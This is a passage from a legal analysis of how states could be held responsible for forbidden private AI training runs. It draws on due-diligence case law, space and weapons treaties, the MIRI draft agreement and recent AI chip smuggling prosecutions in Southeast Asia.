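The standard also rises with risk. The Seabed Disputes Chamber expected more care for riskier activities, and held that a sponsoring state cannot ignore plausible signs of danger just because scientific evidence is incomplete. The climate opinion links the standard to the probability and seriousness of the harm, and calls it stringent for climate change. States need legislation, administrative procedures and working enforcement that cover private as well as public operators. Where existing technology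 can easily address a risk, the ICJ expects states to use it, taking account of its cost and their means.

That last point could matter for chips that report their own location. If they became cheap and common, a government that let data centres operate without them would find it harder to call its supervision reasonable. The opinion is advisory and concerns the environment, so it would guide a tribunal in an AI dispute but not bind it. Caroline Foster, of the University of Auckland, observes that the opinion gives relatively little attention to private actors overall, though she thinks this could be a strength because it keeps the focus on governments.

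### Applying the duty to chip controls

Suppose that an AI agreement requires its members to take all reasonable measures to prevent forbidden training runs. A state that accused another of failing in this duty would need evidence on several points:

- whether officials knew about the chips or the run, or would have known if they had made ordinary checks;
- what the government could have done, given its money, staff, legal powers and influence over the company;
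- whether national law prohibited the run and gave officials power to stop it;
- whether anyone enforced that law, through inspections, penalties and a response to warnings;
- how dangerous the activity was, since a data centre able to train a frontier model calls for more attention than a university cluster.

In the first case, B has good laws but no inspections. It requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to register them, but for three years its registry has accepted every form without sending anyone to check. The company in the warehouse never registers. Under *Pulp Mills*, due diligence requires a state to enforce its laws as well as pass them, and B would find it hard to defend a complete absence of checks on an activity that the members had agreed was dangerous.

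B might reply that inspecting registered sites would never have led it to an unregistered one. The reply has some force, because in *Bosnian Genocide* the ICJ asked about measures that might have contributed to prevention. The accuser would do better to name a measure that could have exposed this warehouse, such as asking electricity companies to report large new connections or offering rewards to informants. Comparing the registry with customs records would catch a buyer who imported chips openly and did not register them, but would not reveal chips that smugglers had kept out of the records.

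B did not have to visit every building. If it had carried out random inspections, investigated discrepancies and followed up tips, it would probably have met its duty even if it had missed this company. Without any such programme, B could well be in breach, but a state seeking compensation would still have to prove that those checks would have stopped the run.

The second government, D, is a transit state: the smuggled chips passed through it on their way to B. D is a poor country with a busy port, and has six customs inspectors for tens of thousands of containers a year. The ICJ treats a state's capabilities as a key factor, and accepts that a state may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures if it lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information. If nobody had told D about the shipment, D would probably not be responsible for missing it.

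The result would change if another government had sent D the container number and D had let the ship leave. Six inspectors can hold one container. Albania was in a similar position in 1946. It had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats, but the Court required it only to send a warning, not to clear the minefield. The climate opinion likewise says that limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state from due diligence altogether. D could also ask richer members for help, and a record of those requests would help show that it had tried.

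The seabed opinion gives poor states less leeway than the climate opinion does. The Chamber held that sponsors' general duties apply equally to developed and developing countries, though some specific duties vary with capability. It feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries wherever regulation was lightest, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". The difference makes sense if it depends on what the state has chosen to do. A sponsor invites a particular company into a hazardous business, whereas D only has a port on the route. If D began to attract data centres by advertising light regulation, it would look much more like a sponsor, and its poverty would be a weaker excuse.

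### Regulating cloud providers

Little legal work applies the due diligence duty to the companies that supply computing power. One exception is *From Compute to Coercion*, a proposal about AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance that stay below the threshold of force. Under the proposal, governments would meet their own due diligence duties, where they have them, by regulating cloud companies, because these companies can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. It does not claim that the companies themselves owe due diligence under international law.

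The burden on each provider would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, what the provider knew, and its means, control over the infrastructure and leverage over the customer. Governments could require providers to check customers' identities, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases.

These measures would fit a cap on training runs fairly well. Suppose the company rented its 2,000 chips from a cloud provider in B instead of smuggling them. If B required providers to check customers' identities and audited those checks, and the company used convincing forged documents, B would have a good defence. If B let providers rent thousands of chips to anonymous customers, it would have given up an obvious way to learn about the run. The proposal does not help with a warehouse that has no commercial provider, and it does not settle when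 the duty of due diligence applies.

Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in 2026 that states should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of the AI systems they use in cyber operations, because the way these systems work makes intentions hard to reconstruct. His argument concerns a state's own operations, so it supports a duty to police private laboratories only by analogy. Foreseeability would still be a sensible test for that duty, since it depends on what a competent regulator would have expected, not on what a minister privately believed.

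### Is there a duty without a treaty?

Critics say due diligence is too vague to guide anyone. The Seabed Disputes Chamber conceded that its content is hard to describe precisely and can change as knowledge and risks change. A government cannot be sure in advance how many inspectors are enough, and a rival state can always find something it failed to do. This flexibility suits AI, because a list of required measures could soon be out of date. But the vagueness makes the duty most useful in extreme cases. Albania knew about the mines and said nothing, and Serbia had exceptional influence and did not use it. Uruguay won on that issue because it had regulated its mill and could produce evidence about the pollution.

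The more serious objection is that general international law may contain no duty to prevent dangerous AI training. *Pulp Mills*, *Bosnian Genocide* and the seabed opinion all interpreted treaties, and in *Bosnian Genocide* the ICJ said that it was not laying down a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. The *Corfu Channel* rule applies without a treaty, but it protects the existing rights of other states, and no general rule gives them a right that nobody in B should train a large model.

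The duty in the ICJ's climate opinion also binds states that have joined no climate treaty, and a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger it. However, the duty concerns harm to the environment. The court could also rely on a strong scientific consensus about the danger, whereas experts disagree much more about catastrophic risks from AI. The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm do not fill this gap, because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Governments have not even agreed that international law requires them to exercise due diligence when hackers operate from their territory.

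General international law would be more useful if a model had already caused harm. If criminals in B used a model to shut down a neighbour's hospitals, and B knew and did nothing, the neighbour could cite *Corfu Channel* to argue that B had allowed the criminals to violate the neighbour's rights. But an AI agreement would be meant to stop the training run months earlier, before any other state had been harmed. At that stage, it is safest to assume that governments would owe each other only what they had promised.

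## Treaty clauses that make states answer for private actors

An AI agreement can replace the general rules on control and due diligence, but only to the extent that its wording does so. Under Article 55 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), known as the ILC Articles, the general rules give way "where and to the extent that" special rules govern the matter. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the two rules must conflict, or the drafters must have meant one to exclude the other; covering the same subject is not enough. If an agreement's clause on private actors is vague, an accuser may still have to prove effective control.

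Space law and weapons treaties offer the main models for such clauses.

### Responsibility for national activities

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. They are also responsible for ensuring that these activities comply with the treaty. The article requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state.

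Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. It admits companies but makes governments responsible for them. Lawyers still disagree about how far that responsibility goes, and Stotler's *Interpretation as Creation* (2025) compares the leading view with its main challenger.

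Bin Cheng, whose reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty most space lawyers accept, thought that a breach by a private space company was its government's own breach. He observed that treaties often require states to ensure that companies comply, which normally creates only a duty of due diligence. Article VI makes states responsible for "national activities" in space "and" for ensuring that those activities comply with the treaty, so the first responsibility must add something to the second. If "national activities" meant only what governments do, directly or through companies they control, the article would merely repeat the general rules of state responsibility. Cheng concluded that the phrase covers any space activity a state has legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger claim to jurisdiction.

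Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, argued in 2010 that "national activities" means activities of the nation. Elsewhere in the treaty, "national" refers to acts of the state, and Article IX distinguishes a state's activities from those of its "nationals". He also thought a treaty of basic principles was unlikely to change the law dramatically, especially as the negotiators had said little about the sentence. On his reading, a company's act is the state's own only if the ordinary rules make it so. Stotler finds both readings defensible. Schmeichel follows the standard method of treaty interpretation more closely, but he omits the earlier records of the Soviet–American impasse, which support Cheng.

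Under a middle position, a state answers only for its duties to authorise and supervise, and can clear itself by showing that it performed them and that the company acted beyond its reach. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, records this view, which he had himself defended, but reports that Cheng's reading prevails.

Governments have acted as if the broad reading might be right. New Zealand requires permits for overseas launches and payloads, and Canada's law on remote sensing satellites may apply to Canadians anywhere in the world. Stotler treats such laws as evidence that states accept Cheng's view. Pedrazzi points out that they may only show prudence, since a government unsure of the law will want to protect itself. For an AI agreement, the motive would matter less than the effect, because governments would have a reason to supervise their companies whether they accepted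 the broad reading or were only unsure of the law.

The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this argument with one sentence, such as "the conduct of a company that is based in a Party, or operates on its territory, is an act of that Party". They would also have to decide whether to hold two governments responsible at once, which Pedrazzi regards as a consequence of the broad reading. In the warehouse case, A and B would both be treated as having trained the forbidden model, and neither could defend itself by proving that it had searched for the warehouse.

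### Liability without fault

A treaty can also make a state pay for damage even if the state did nothing wrong. The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention) makes a "launching State" "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A state qualifies if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility, and these facts are usually easy to establish. For damage to another state's space object in orbit, however, the victim must prove fault.

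According to Pedrazzi, if an accident has several launching states, the victim state can claim the full sum from any of them. A launching state can escape absolute liability only by proving that the claimant, or people it represents, acted with gross negligence or intent. It loses that defence if its own activity broke international law.

In January 1978 the Soviet military satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear power source, fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive fragments over a large uninhabited area. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, arguing that the contamination had damaged property by making the land unfit for use. In a 1981 protocol, reproduced in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement". The Soviet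 Union never expressly accepted that the convention made it liable.

The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not test liability for a private launch. It does show that strict liability removes only one of a claimant's problems. Canada did not have to prove fault, but it still had to argue about what counted as damage. It also could not force a binding decision, because a claims commission's award under the convention is binding only if both parties have agreed to that.

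An AI agreement could make the state where the chips are and the state where the company is based liable on similar terms. The accuser would only have to find the warehouse and look up where the company is based. But liability clauses cover damage, and there may be none if inspectors find the model before anyone uses it. The UN General Assembly addressed a similar problem in 1992 by declaring that compensation for accidents with nuclear-powered satellites should include the costs of search, recovery and clean-up. An equivalent rule could make either state pay for investigating the run and securing the model. It would be a modest deterrent, and compensation would mean little after the kind of catastrophe Scher and colleagues fear.

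### Duties to prohibit, prevent and punish

Weapons treaties mostly require governments to act against private conduct rather than treating that conduct as the state's own. Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The duty to prohibit calls for a law, and the duty to prevent calls for enforcement. Because members promise to take measures, an accuser would have to identify a necessary measure that the government did not take.

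In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, using a strain that turned out to be harmless. Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1982, but no other member lodged a formal complaint that it had failed to prevent the attack. Governments may hesitate to accuse a state of failing in its duty to prevent an attack when that state is itself a victim.

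Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws against forbidden activity by people and companies on its territory, and to extend those laws to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A similar clause in an AI agreement would defeat C's claim that its citizens are free to work where they choose. C would have to make the engineers' work in B a crime, although catching them there would be a separate problem. The clause would not reach A's company in the same way, because the rule on acts abroad covers only natural persons, meaning human beings.

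A breach of this duty is unusually easy to prove because anyone can read a state's statutes. But a government could pass the right statute without intending to enforce it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that applied the convention to American companies and citizens as a precedent for restricting private industry under an AI agreement.

These clauses bind only the states that accept them, so a smuggler can move to a country that has not joined. The UN Security Council tried to close that gap for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states that have not ratified any treaty on the subject.

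Resolution 1540 forbids all states from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against those actors and the people who assist or finance them. They must account for and protect related materials, police their borders, and control exports and transshipment. The resolution defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which can include an official who trades privately.

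The resolution does not make a smuggler's act the state's own, and the word "appropriate" leaves each government some room to decide how much control is enough. A similar resolution on AI would bind B even if B had refused to join the agreement. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto it. It would also revive the objection, which several governments raised in 2004, that a council of fifteen states should not legislate for the rest.

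### The MIRI draft's provisions

Scher and colleagues compare their draft treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons. They consider that promise too weak for superintelligence, because they think nobody can be allowed to build one even once. Under Article I of their draft, each member "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and does not "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards it.

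The draft omits the Biological Weapons Convention's phrase about taking necessary measures. Read literally, Article I imposes an obligation of result, though a tribunal might interpret it as only a duty of effort, as the ICJ did with the obligation to prevent genocide.

Under Article V, each member "ensures" that every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of smaller quantities. The difference in wording presumably means that "ensures" requires more than effort, although the Seabed Disputes Chamber read the same verb as creating a duty of effort. One sentence stating which kind of duty each article creates would remove the doubt.

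Under Article II, development that breaks the limits in Article IV without authorisation from the agreement's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The company in the warehouse could not defend itself by saying that its model was meant for weather forecasting. The presumption matters because other provisions, including those on the use of force, depend on a project's aim.

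The presumption does not establish whose aim it was, so an accuser would still need evidence connecting the run with A's government. Drafters could add another presumption, that a government knows about any undeclared cluster above a certain size on its territory unless the government shows otherwise. The treaty would have to create this rule expressly, because the ICJ refused in *Corfu Channel* to presume knowledge from territorial control alone.

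Article IV also requires each member to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, including runs by private entities, and to report and halt any illegal run it discovers. The duty to halt is more useful because it applies from the day B learns of the run, whatever B knew before.

Article VI, on the chip trade, is weaker. It provides that "No Party sells or transfers" AI chips without authorisation and tracking, but most sellers are companies. Under the general rules, a dealer's sale does not count as an act of the state, so a smuggler could supply the warehouse without any government breaching that sentence. Article V narrows the gap by requiring members to give 14 days' notice of planned transfers, as does Article I by forbidding them to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. It would be better to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires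 its members to forbid private actors to do anything that it forbids states to do.

Article VIII covers private actors. Each member "prohibits and prevents prohibited research by any entity within its jurisdiction", and members must not assist such research by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it, or by providing controlled chips. A government that paid for forbidden research but did not direct it would still be in breach, because the payment itself would be a breach and the accuser would not have to prove control. The accuser would presumably have to show that the government knew what the money was for, since otherwise any general research grant could put a government in breach.

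In their notes, Scher and colleagues consider a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to remotely operate chips in a third. They intend the list of forbidden kinds of assistance to make each state responsible for prohibiting and preventing the activity within its own jurisdiction. That would be a good rule for the warehouse case, because A, B and C could not excuse themselves by blaming one another.

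The text supports this result less clearly than the notes do. The list restrains "Parties", so it does not clearly cover a private landlord who hosts the chips. An accuser would have to rely on the separate duty to prevent research by any entity. Article VIII also concerns research, such as work on more efficient training methods. If the company used familiar methods but exceeded the computing limit, only Article IV would clearly apply, and it has no such list.

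Article IX requires each member to create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, penalises forbidden research and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The penalties apply to "domestic researchers and organizations". C's engineers would probably not count as domestic researchers in C once they have moved to B, and the article has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on nationals abroad.

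### The clauses applied to the warehouse

Suppose A, B, C and the transit state D have all joined an AI agreement, and no government ordered the run or knew about it. The table shows the likely result under each clause, with the older clauses adapted to training runs and chips.

| Clause | Which state answers | For what | What the accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI (Cheng's reading) | A and B | The training run itself | The run broke the cap, and the company was based in A and operated in B |
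| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI (supervision reading) | A and B | Poor licensing or supervision | The run broke the cap; A and B can then clear themselves by showing proper supervision |
| Liability Convention | B, and probably A | Damage that the model causes | The damage and its cause, but not fault |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | B, and A for work at the company's headquarters | Having no ban, or not enforcing it | A necessary measure that the government did not take |
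| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Any of A, B and C whose law falls short | Having no adequate criminal law | A gap in the statutes, including C's failure to cover citizens abroad |
| Resolution 1540 | Any state, including D and non-members | Weak laws, border checks or export controls | A missing or unenforced control |
| MIRI draft, Articles I and IV | B, and A if its jurisdiction covers the company's foreign work | Failing to prevent or report the run | The run took place within the state's jurisdiction; on a softer reading, also a lack of effort |
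| MIRI draft, Article V | B | An undeclared cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site |
| MIRI draft, Article VI | None, unless a government sold the chips | An unauthorised transfer | The seller was a state body or acted for a state |
| MIRI draft, Article VIII | A, B and C, each for its own part | Failing to prevent forbidden research, or assisting it | The project involved forbidden research, and part of it fell within the state's jurisdiction |
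| MIRI draft, Article IX | Any state without an agency or penalties | Failing to set them up | The missing agency or law |

State B could be held responsible under almost every clause because the warehouse is on its territory. State C is mostly free of responsibility unless the drafters include a rule about citizens abroad, and State D is free of it unless they include one about goods in transit.

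### Costs of stricter clauses

Strict clauses make it harder for states to deny responsibility. Under Cheng's reading, it would not legally matter whether state A knew about the run, so nobody would have to find the official who might have approved it.

The usual objection to these clauses is that governments will refuse to sign. The Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties, so broad responsibility does not always deter states. But governments carried out nearly all space activity in 1967, and Stotler notes that the Soviet Union had no private enterprises, so responsibility for them placed no burden on it. Private AI companies already exist, and attribution would burden the United States and China most because they have the most developers. The agreement would also need those two states' membership most.

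A strict clause also makes governments answer for violations they could not stop, such as a forbidden run in the one warehouse that diligent inspectors missed. A hostile intelligence service could set up a front company in a rival's territory, start a forbidden run and then expose it. A strict clause may also discourage governments from searching for illegal clusters, because finding one would give them evidence of their own breach. The agreement could reduce this problem by promising lighter consequences to members that report and halt a violation themselves.

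Responsibility can also make governments slow to approve harmless work. Stotler thinks this has happened in space, where regulators have hesitated over new activities such as servicing satellites in orbit and using resources from the Moon. He cites a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, alluded to concerns about supervision and potential responsibility. Hesitation over a training run near the cap might be welcome, but it could also delay the medical and other specialised uses of AI that the MIRI draft is meant to preserve.

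Attribution can affect how the law is interpreted, as well as who is to blame. Stotler discusses law professor Melissa Durkee's argument that if private space activities count as the state's own, they may also count as state practice, which helps determine what treaties and customary law mean. If an AI company repeatedly split large training runs into smaller ones and its government did not object, this might then help establish that the agreement allowed splitting runs.

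The most serious drawback may be surveillance, because a government that answers for every violation has a reason to watch everyone who could commit one. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences, while the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI probably runs to millions. In their draft, they suggest interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment. They concede that governments could misuse such measures for authoritarian ends, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, and that narrow powers and transparency would help.

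That comparison does not show how much monitoring is enough, and a clause that punishes every failure sets no upper limit on it. A duty to take reasonable measures can set a limit, because the agreement can list the measures and exclude intrusive ones. Governments can also use incentives. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

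The strictest duties make most sense where a government can ensure success itself. Any member can pass a law covering its citizens abroad, create an agency, keep a chip register, and stop a training run once it knows where the run is, so the agreement could reasonably accept no excuse for failing to do these things. For hidden projects, a duty of reasonable effort is fairer, with a presumption that the government knew about any large undeclared cluster. The government would then have to explain itself, which makes sense because it has better access to the evidence. Drafters could then make the state where a project is located pay for shutting it down without declaring that the state had trained the model.

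## Smuggled chips and evaded sanctions: the states along the route

State D, the transit state with six customs inspectors, is invented, but Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have faced a similar problem since the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Smugglers allegedly sent billions of dollars' worth of servers containing these chips through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have brought criminal cases under national law and have not accused any government in them of breaking a treaty. These cases are still the best public evidence of what governments along such a route know about smuggling and do about it.

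### How the goods travel

A typical diversion begins with a sale that looks lawful. A manufacturer sells servers to a company in a country to which it can sell without an American licence, and the company says it will use them itself. If the company is a front, it ships the servers on to the real buyer. That shipment breaks American law even if it starts in Kuala Lumpur, because US export rules still apply to the goods as they move between countries.

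The exporting state has access to the sales records and the buyer's promises. The transit state can observe containers arriving and leaving, and its police can visit the company's office. The destination state can observe servers crossing its border or appearing in a data centre. The duty to prevent depends largely on what each government knew and could have done. Who gained matters less, because profiting from an act gives investigators a reason to look further but does not make the act attributable to the state.

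### Four cases and their status

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

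Prosecutors have not named the Southeast Asian company. Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm that was ostensibly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China* reports that OBON's chief executive has denied involvement.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Prosecutors must still prove their case against Liaw. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

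In early October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say he sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* also reports an allegation that he sold servers to the Chinese government. The American announcement of the Super Micro case mentions only "customers in China".

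Taiwan brought its own case on 24 August 2026, when prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers. They described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The New York Times, which saw the indictment, reported 74 smuggled servers worth nearly $40 million in an article republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The figures may differ because the scheme covered more servers than its members managed to ship.

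The fourth case, involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had produced no criminal charges by early December 2026. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US investigators are examining whether any of it reached China in breach of export controls, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

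The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirmed the criminal investigation in mid-November. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to supply them. RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a CNN report that the Justice Department expects more charges against people tied to Megaspeed. But such investigations can end without charges, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

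### How much computing power $300 million buys

A purchase order in the Lui case allows a rough comparison with the limits in the MIRI draft agreement. It covered 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 per server. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so each chip would have cost about $35,000, including its share of the server. At that price, $300 million buys roughly 8,500 H100s.

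The draft allows 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, and they would need about two years to reach its limit of 10^24 operations. At the same speed per chip, 8,500 H100s would reach it in about 33 hours. If these chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, as in the warehouse example, they would take about three and a half days.

This is a rough upper estimate. Some of the chips in the case were A100s, an older model with about a third of the H100's speed. The $300 million may also include the smugglers' profit, in which case it bought fewer chips. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that all the servers went into one cluster, but they may have been split among several buyers.

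Assessing the single order of 27 servers takes fewer assumptions. It contained about 216 H100s, more than 13 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about eight weeks at full speed, or in four and a half months at 40 per cent of that speed. Parties to an agreement with limits this low would therefore have to treat a $7.6 million shipment as serious and ask what each government along the route knew about it.

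### What the exporting state knew

The United States was the exporting state in the two American prosecutions, and Megaspeed may also have evaded US rules. The United States was the first state to suspect Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and sent agents to question Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, in Singapore that June. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.

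Shipments to Megaspeed continued, and The New York Times found records showing that the company received more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips over the next eight months. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, 17 months after its agents visited. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pushed for a listing for months but that Commerce had the final say, according to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed por la venta ilegal*. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings.

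To list Megaspeed, the government only had to determine that the company was acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. That is much easier than proving a crime, so a lack of proof does not explain the delay well. Officials may have wanted to protect the criminal investigation, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since June 2025.

If an AI agreement had required the United States to take all reasonable measures against diversion, other members could have used this chronology against it. The government suspected the company and had a legal means of restricting its supplies, but waited more than a year to use it. In its defence, the United States could cite its investigation, its inspection and its prosecutions of smugglers. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. A tribunal would probably give credit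 for these efforts, but it would still ask why the listing took so long.

The Super Micro case raises a different problem for an exporting state, because the alleged scheme began inside an American company. Liaw is an American citizen and sat on the company's board. Prosecutors say he and the others deceived Super Micro's compliance staff and tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors. If that is true, the government was a victim of the fraud. Under the general rules, the sales would not count as acts of the United States, which would be responsible only for any weakness in its supervision.

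Private companies often have the best information. In a separate American case, a supplier thought it "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai customer was copied into an email about a compliance review, according to the US Department of Justice. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify who would use the chips in 600 of the servers on order. Such checks can raise doubts before the goods are exported, but the government may not learn of them unless the law requires the company to report them. An AI agreement could require members to pass such a law and to record how quickly officials act on the reports.

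Companies also have commercial reasons not to look closely at their buyers. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the alleged front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. When the New York Times examined Nvidia, about three dozen of its 42,000 employees were on its global trade compliance team. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* notes that local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell, often did the checks on buyers. The US government, by contrast, gained little from the sales except tax revenue, and they undermined its own policy.

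Nvidia told the New York Times in late November that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to run software that reports where their servers are. If such software becomes common, a government that lets its exporters omit it will find it harder to justify that.

### What the transit states could do

Singapore has published the fullest account by any transit state. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government states that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It does prosecute companies that lie to Singapore's authorities or to suppliers. Sending an American chip to China may therefore be a crime in the United States but not in Singapore, unless someone made a false declaration on the way.

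Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. The ministry says Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when US officials made their check. If so, US officials had investigated the company for at least six months without telling the government best placed to search its offices.

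Singapore says the lack of cooperation went both ways. Its police needed records from Super Micro, received little from the company, and asked American authorities for help in July 2025 and several more times from September. The ministry says it has so far received only limited information. Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer, which is compatible with Singapore's account because the police were also investigating other companies.

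In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it lacked the evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. It found that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information about her role. It gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The investigation of Megaspeed and six people other than Huang continues, although none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Between February 2025 and July 2026 Singapore also charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud in the purchase of servers.

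Singapore has a respectable record when judged against a duty of due diligence. It opened its own inquiry, took a passport, asked other governments for evidence and brought charges. A critic could fairly ask why a person who misled the police received only a warning, but the ministry says it has handled other cases in the same way. Its account also shows how much a transit state depends on records held in other countries. An AI agreement could help by requiring exporting states to answer requests for evidence within a fixed time.

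Malaysia had less reason to act when Lui was allegedly shipping servers, because it did not require permits for the transit of American AI chips until July 2025. According to the indictment, however, soon after the 27 servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all of them had gone to China.

The email would not show that Malaysia had approved the shipment. It might have been a reply to an official who was making inquiries, or a message to one who was helping. If a customs officer received it at work, Malaysia could hardly claim ignorance, but an official with no responsibility for trade might have had no reason to pass it on. The servers had already left, so the email could not have helped anyone stop this shipment, but it could have put Malaysia on notice about later ones.

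Malaysia has since done more. According to The Standard's *Megaspeed*, customs officers intercepted at least five illicit shipments of high-end chips in 2026, and the government is investigating Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. The trade ministry says Speedmatrix may bring its own servers into Malaysia but may not export them. Enforcing that condition requires someone to count the servers afterwards.

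The most useful evidence in Thailand concerns electricity. US officials say the servers OBON bought would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre space, which the company did not have. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a project of that size would have been hard to miss. Nvidia denies that it should have been suspicious. It argues that a young company's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, and that firms can use servers as collateral to raise money for data centre space.

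Nvidia's explanation could account for some delay between purchase and use, but not for servers that never arrive. Comparing imports with working capacity also helps to distinguish smuggling from Chinese companies' renting of chips in Southeast Asia, which American rules long allowed. Rented chips still have to be in a building with power, so they would count as working capacity. A Thai regulator could have made this comparison using customs entries and electricity connections.

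That is a reason to think Thailand could have found out, but it isn't evidence that Thailand knew. Head Topics describes OBON as a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort, and a government with high hopes for a firm may be slow to question it. But the allegations concern the company's conduct, and Thailand, like Singapore, had no treaty obligation to keep American chips out of China.

### The buyer's government

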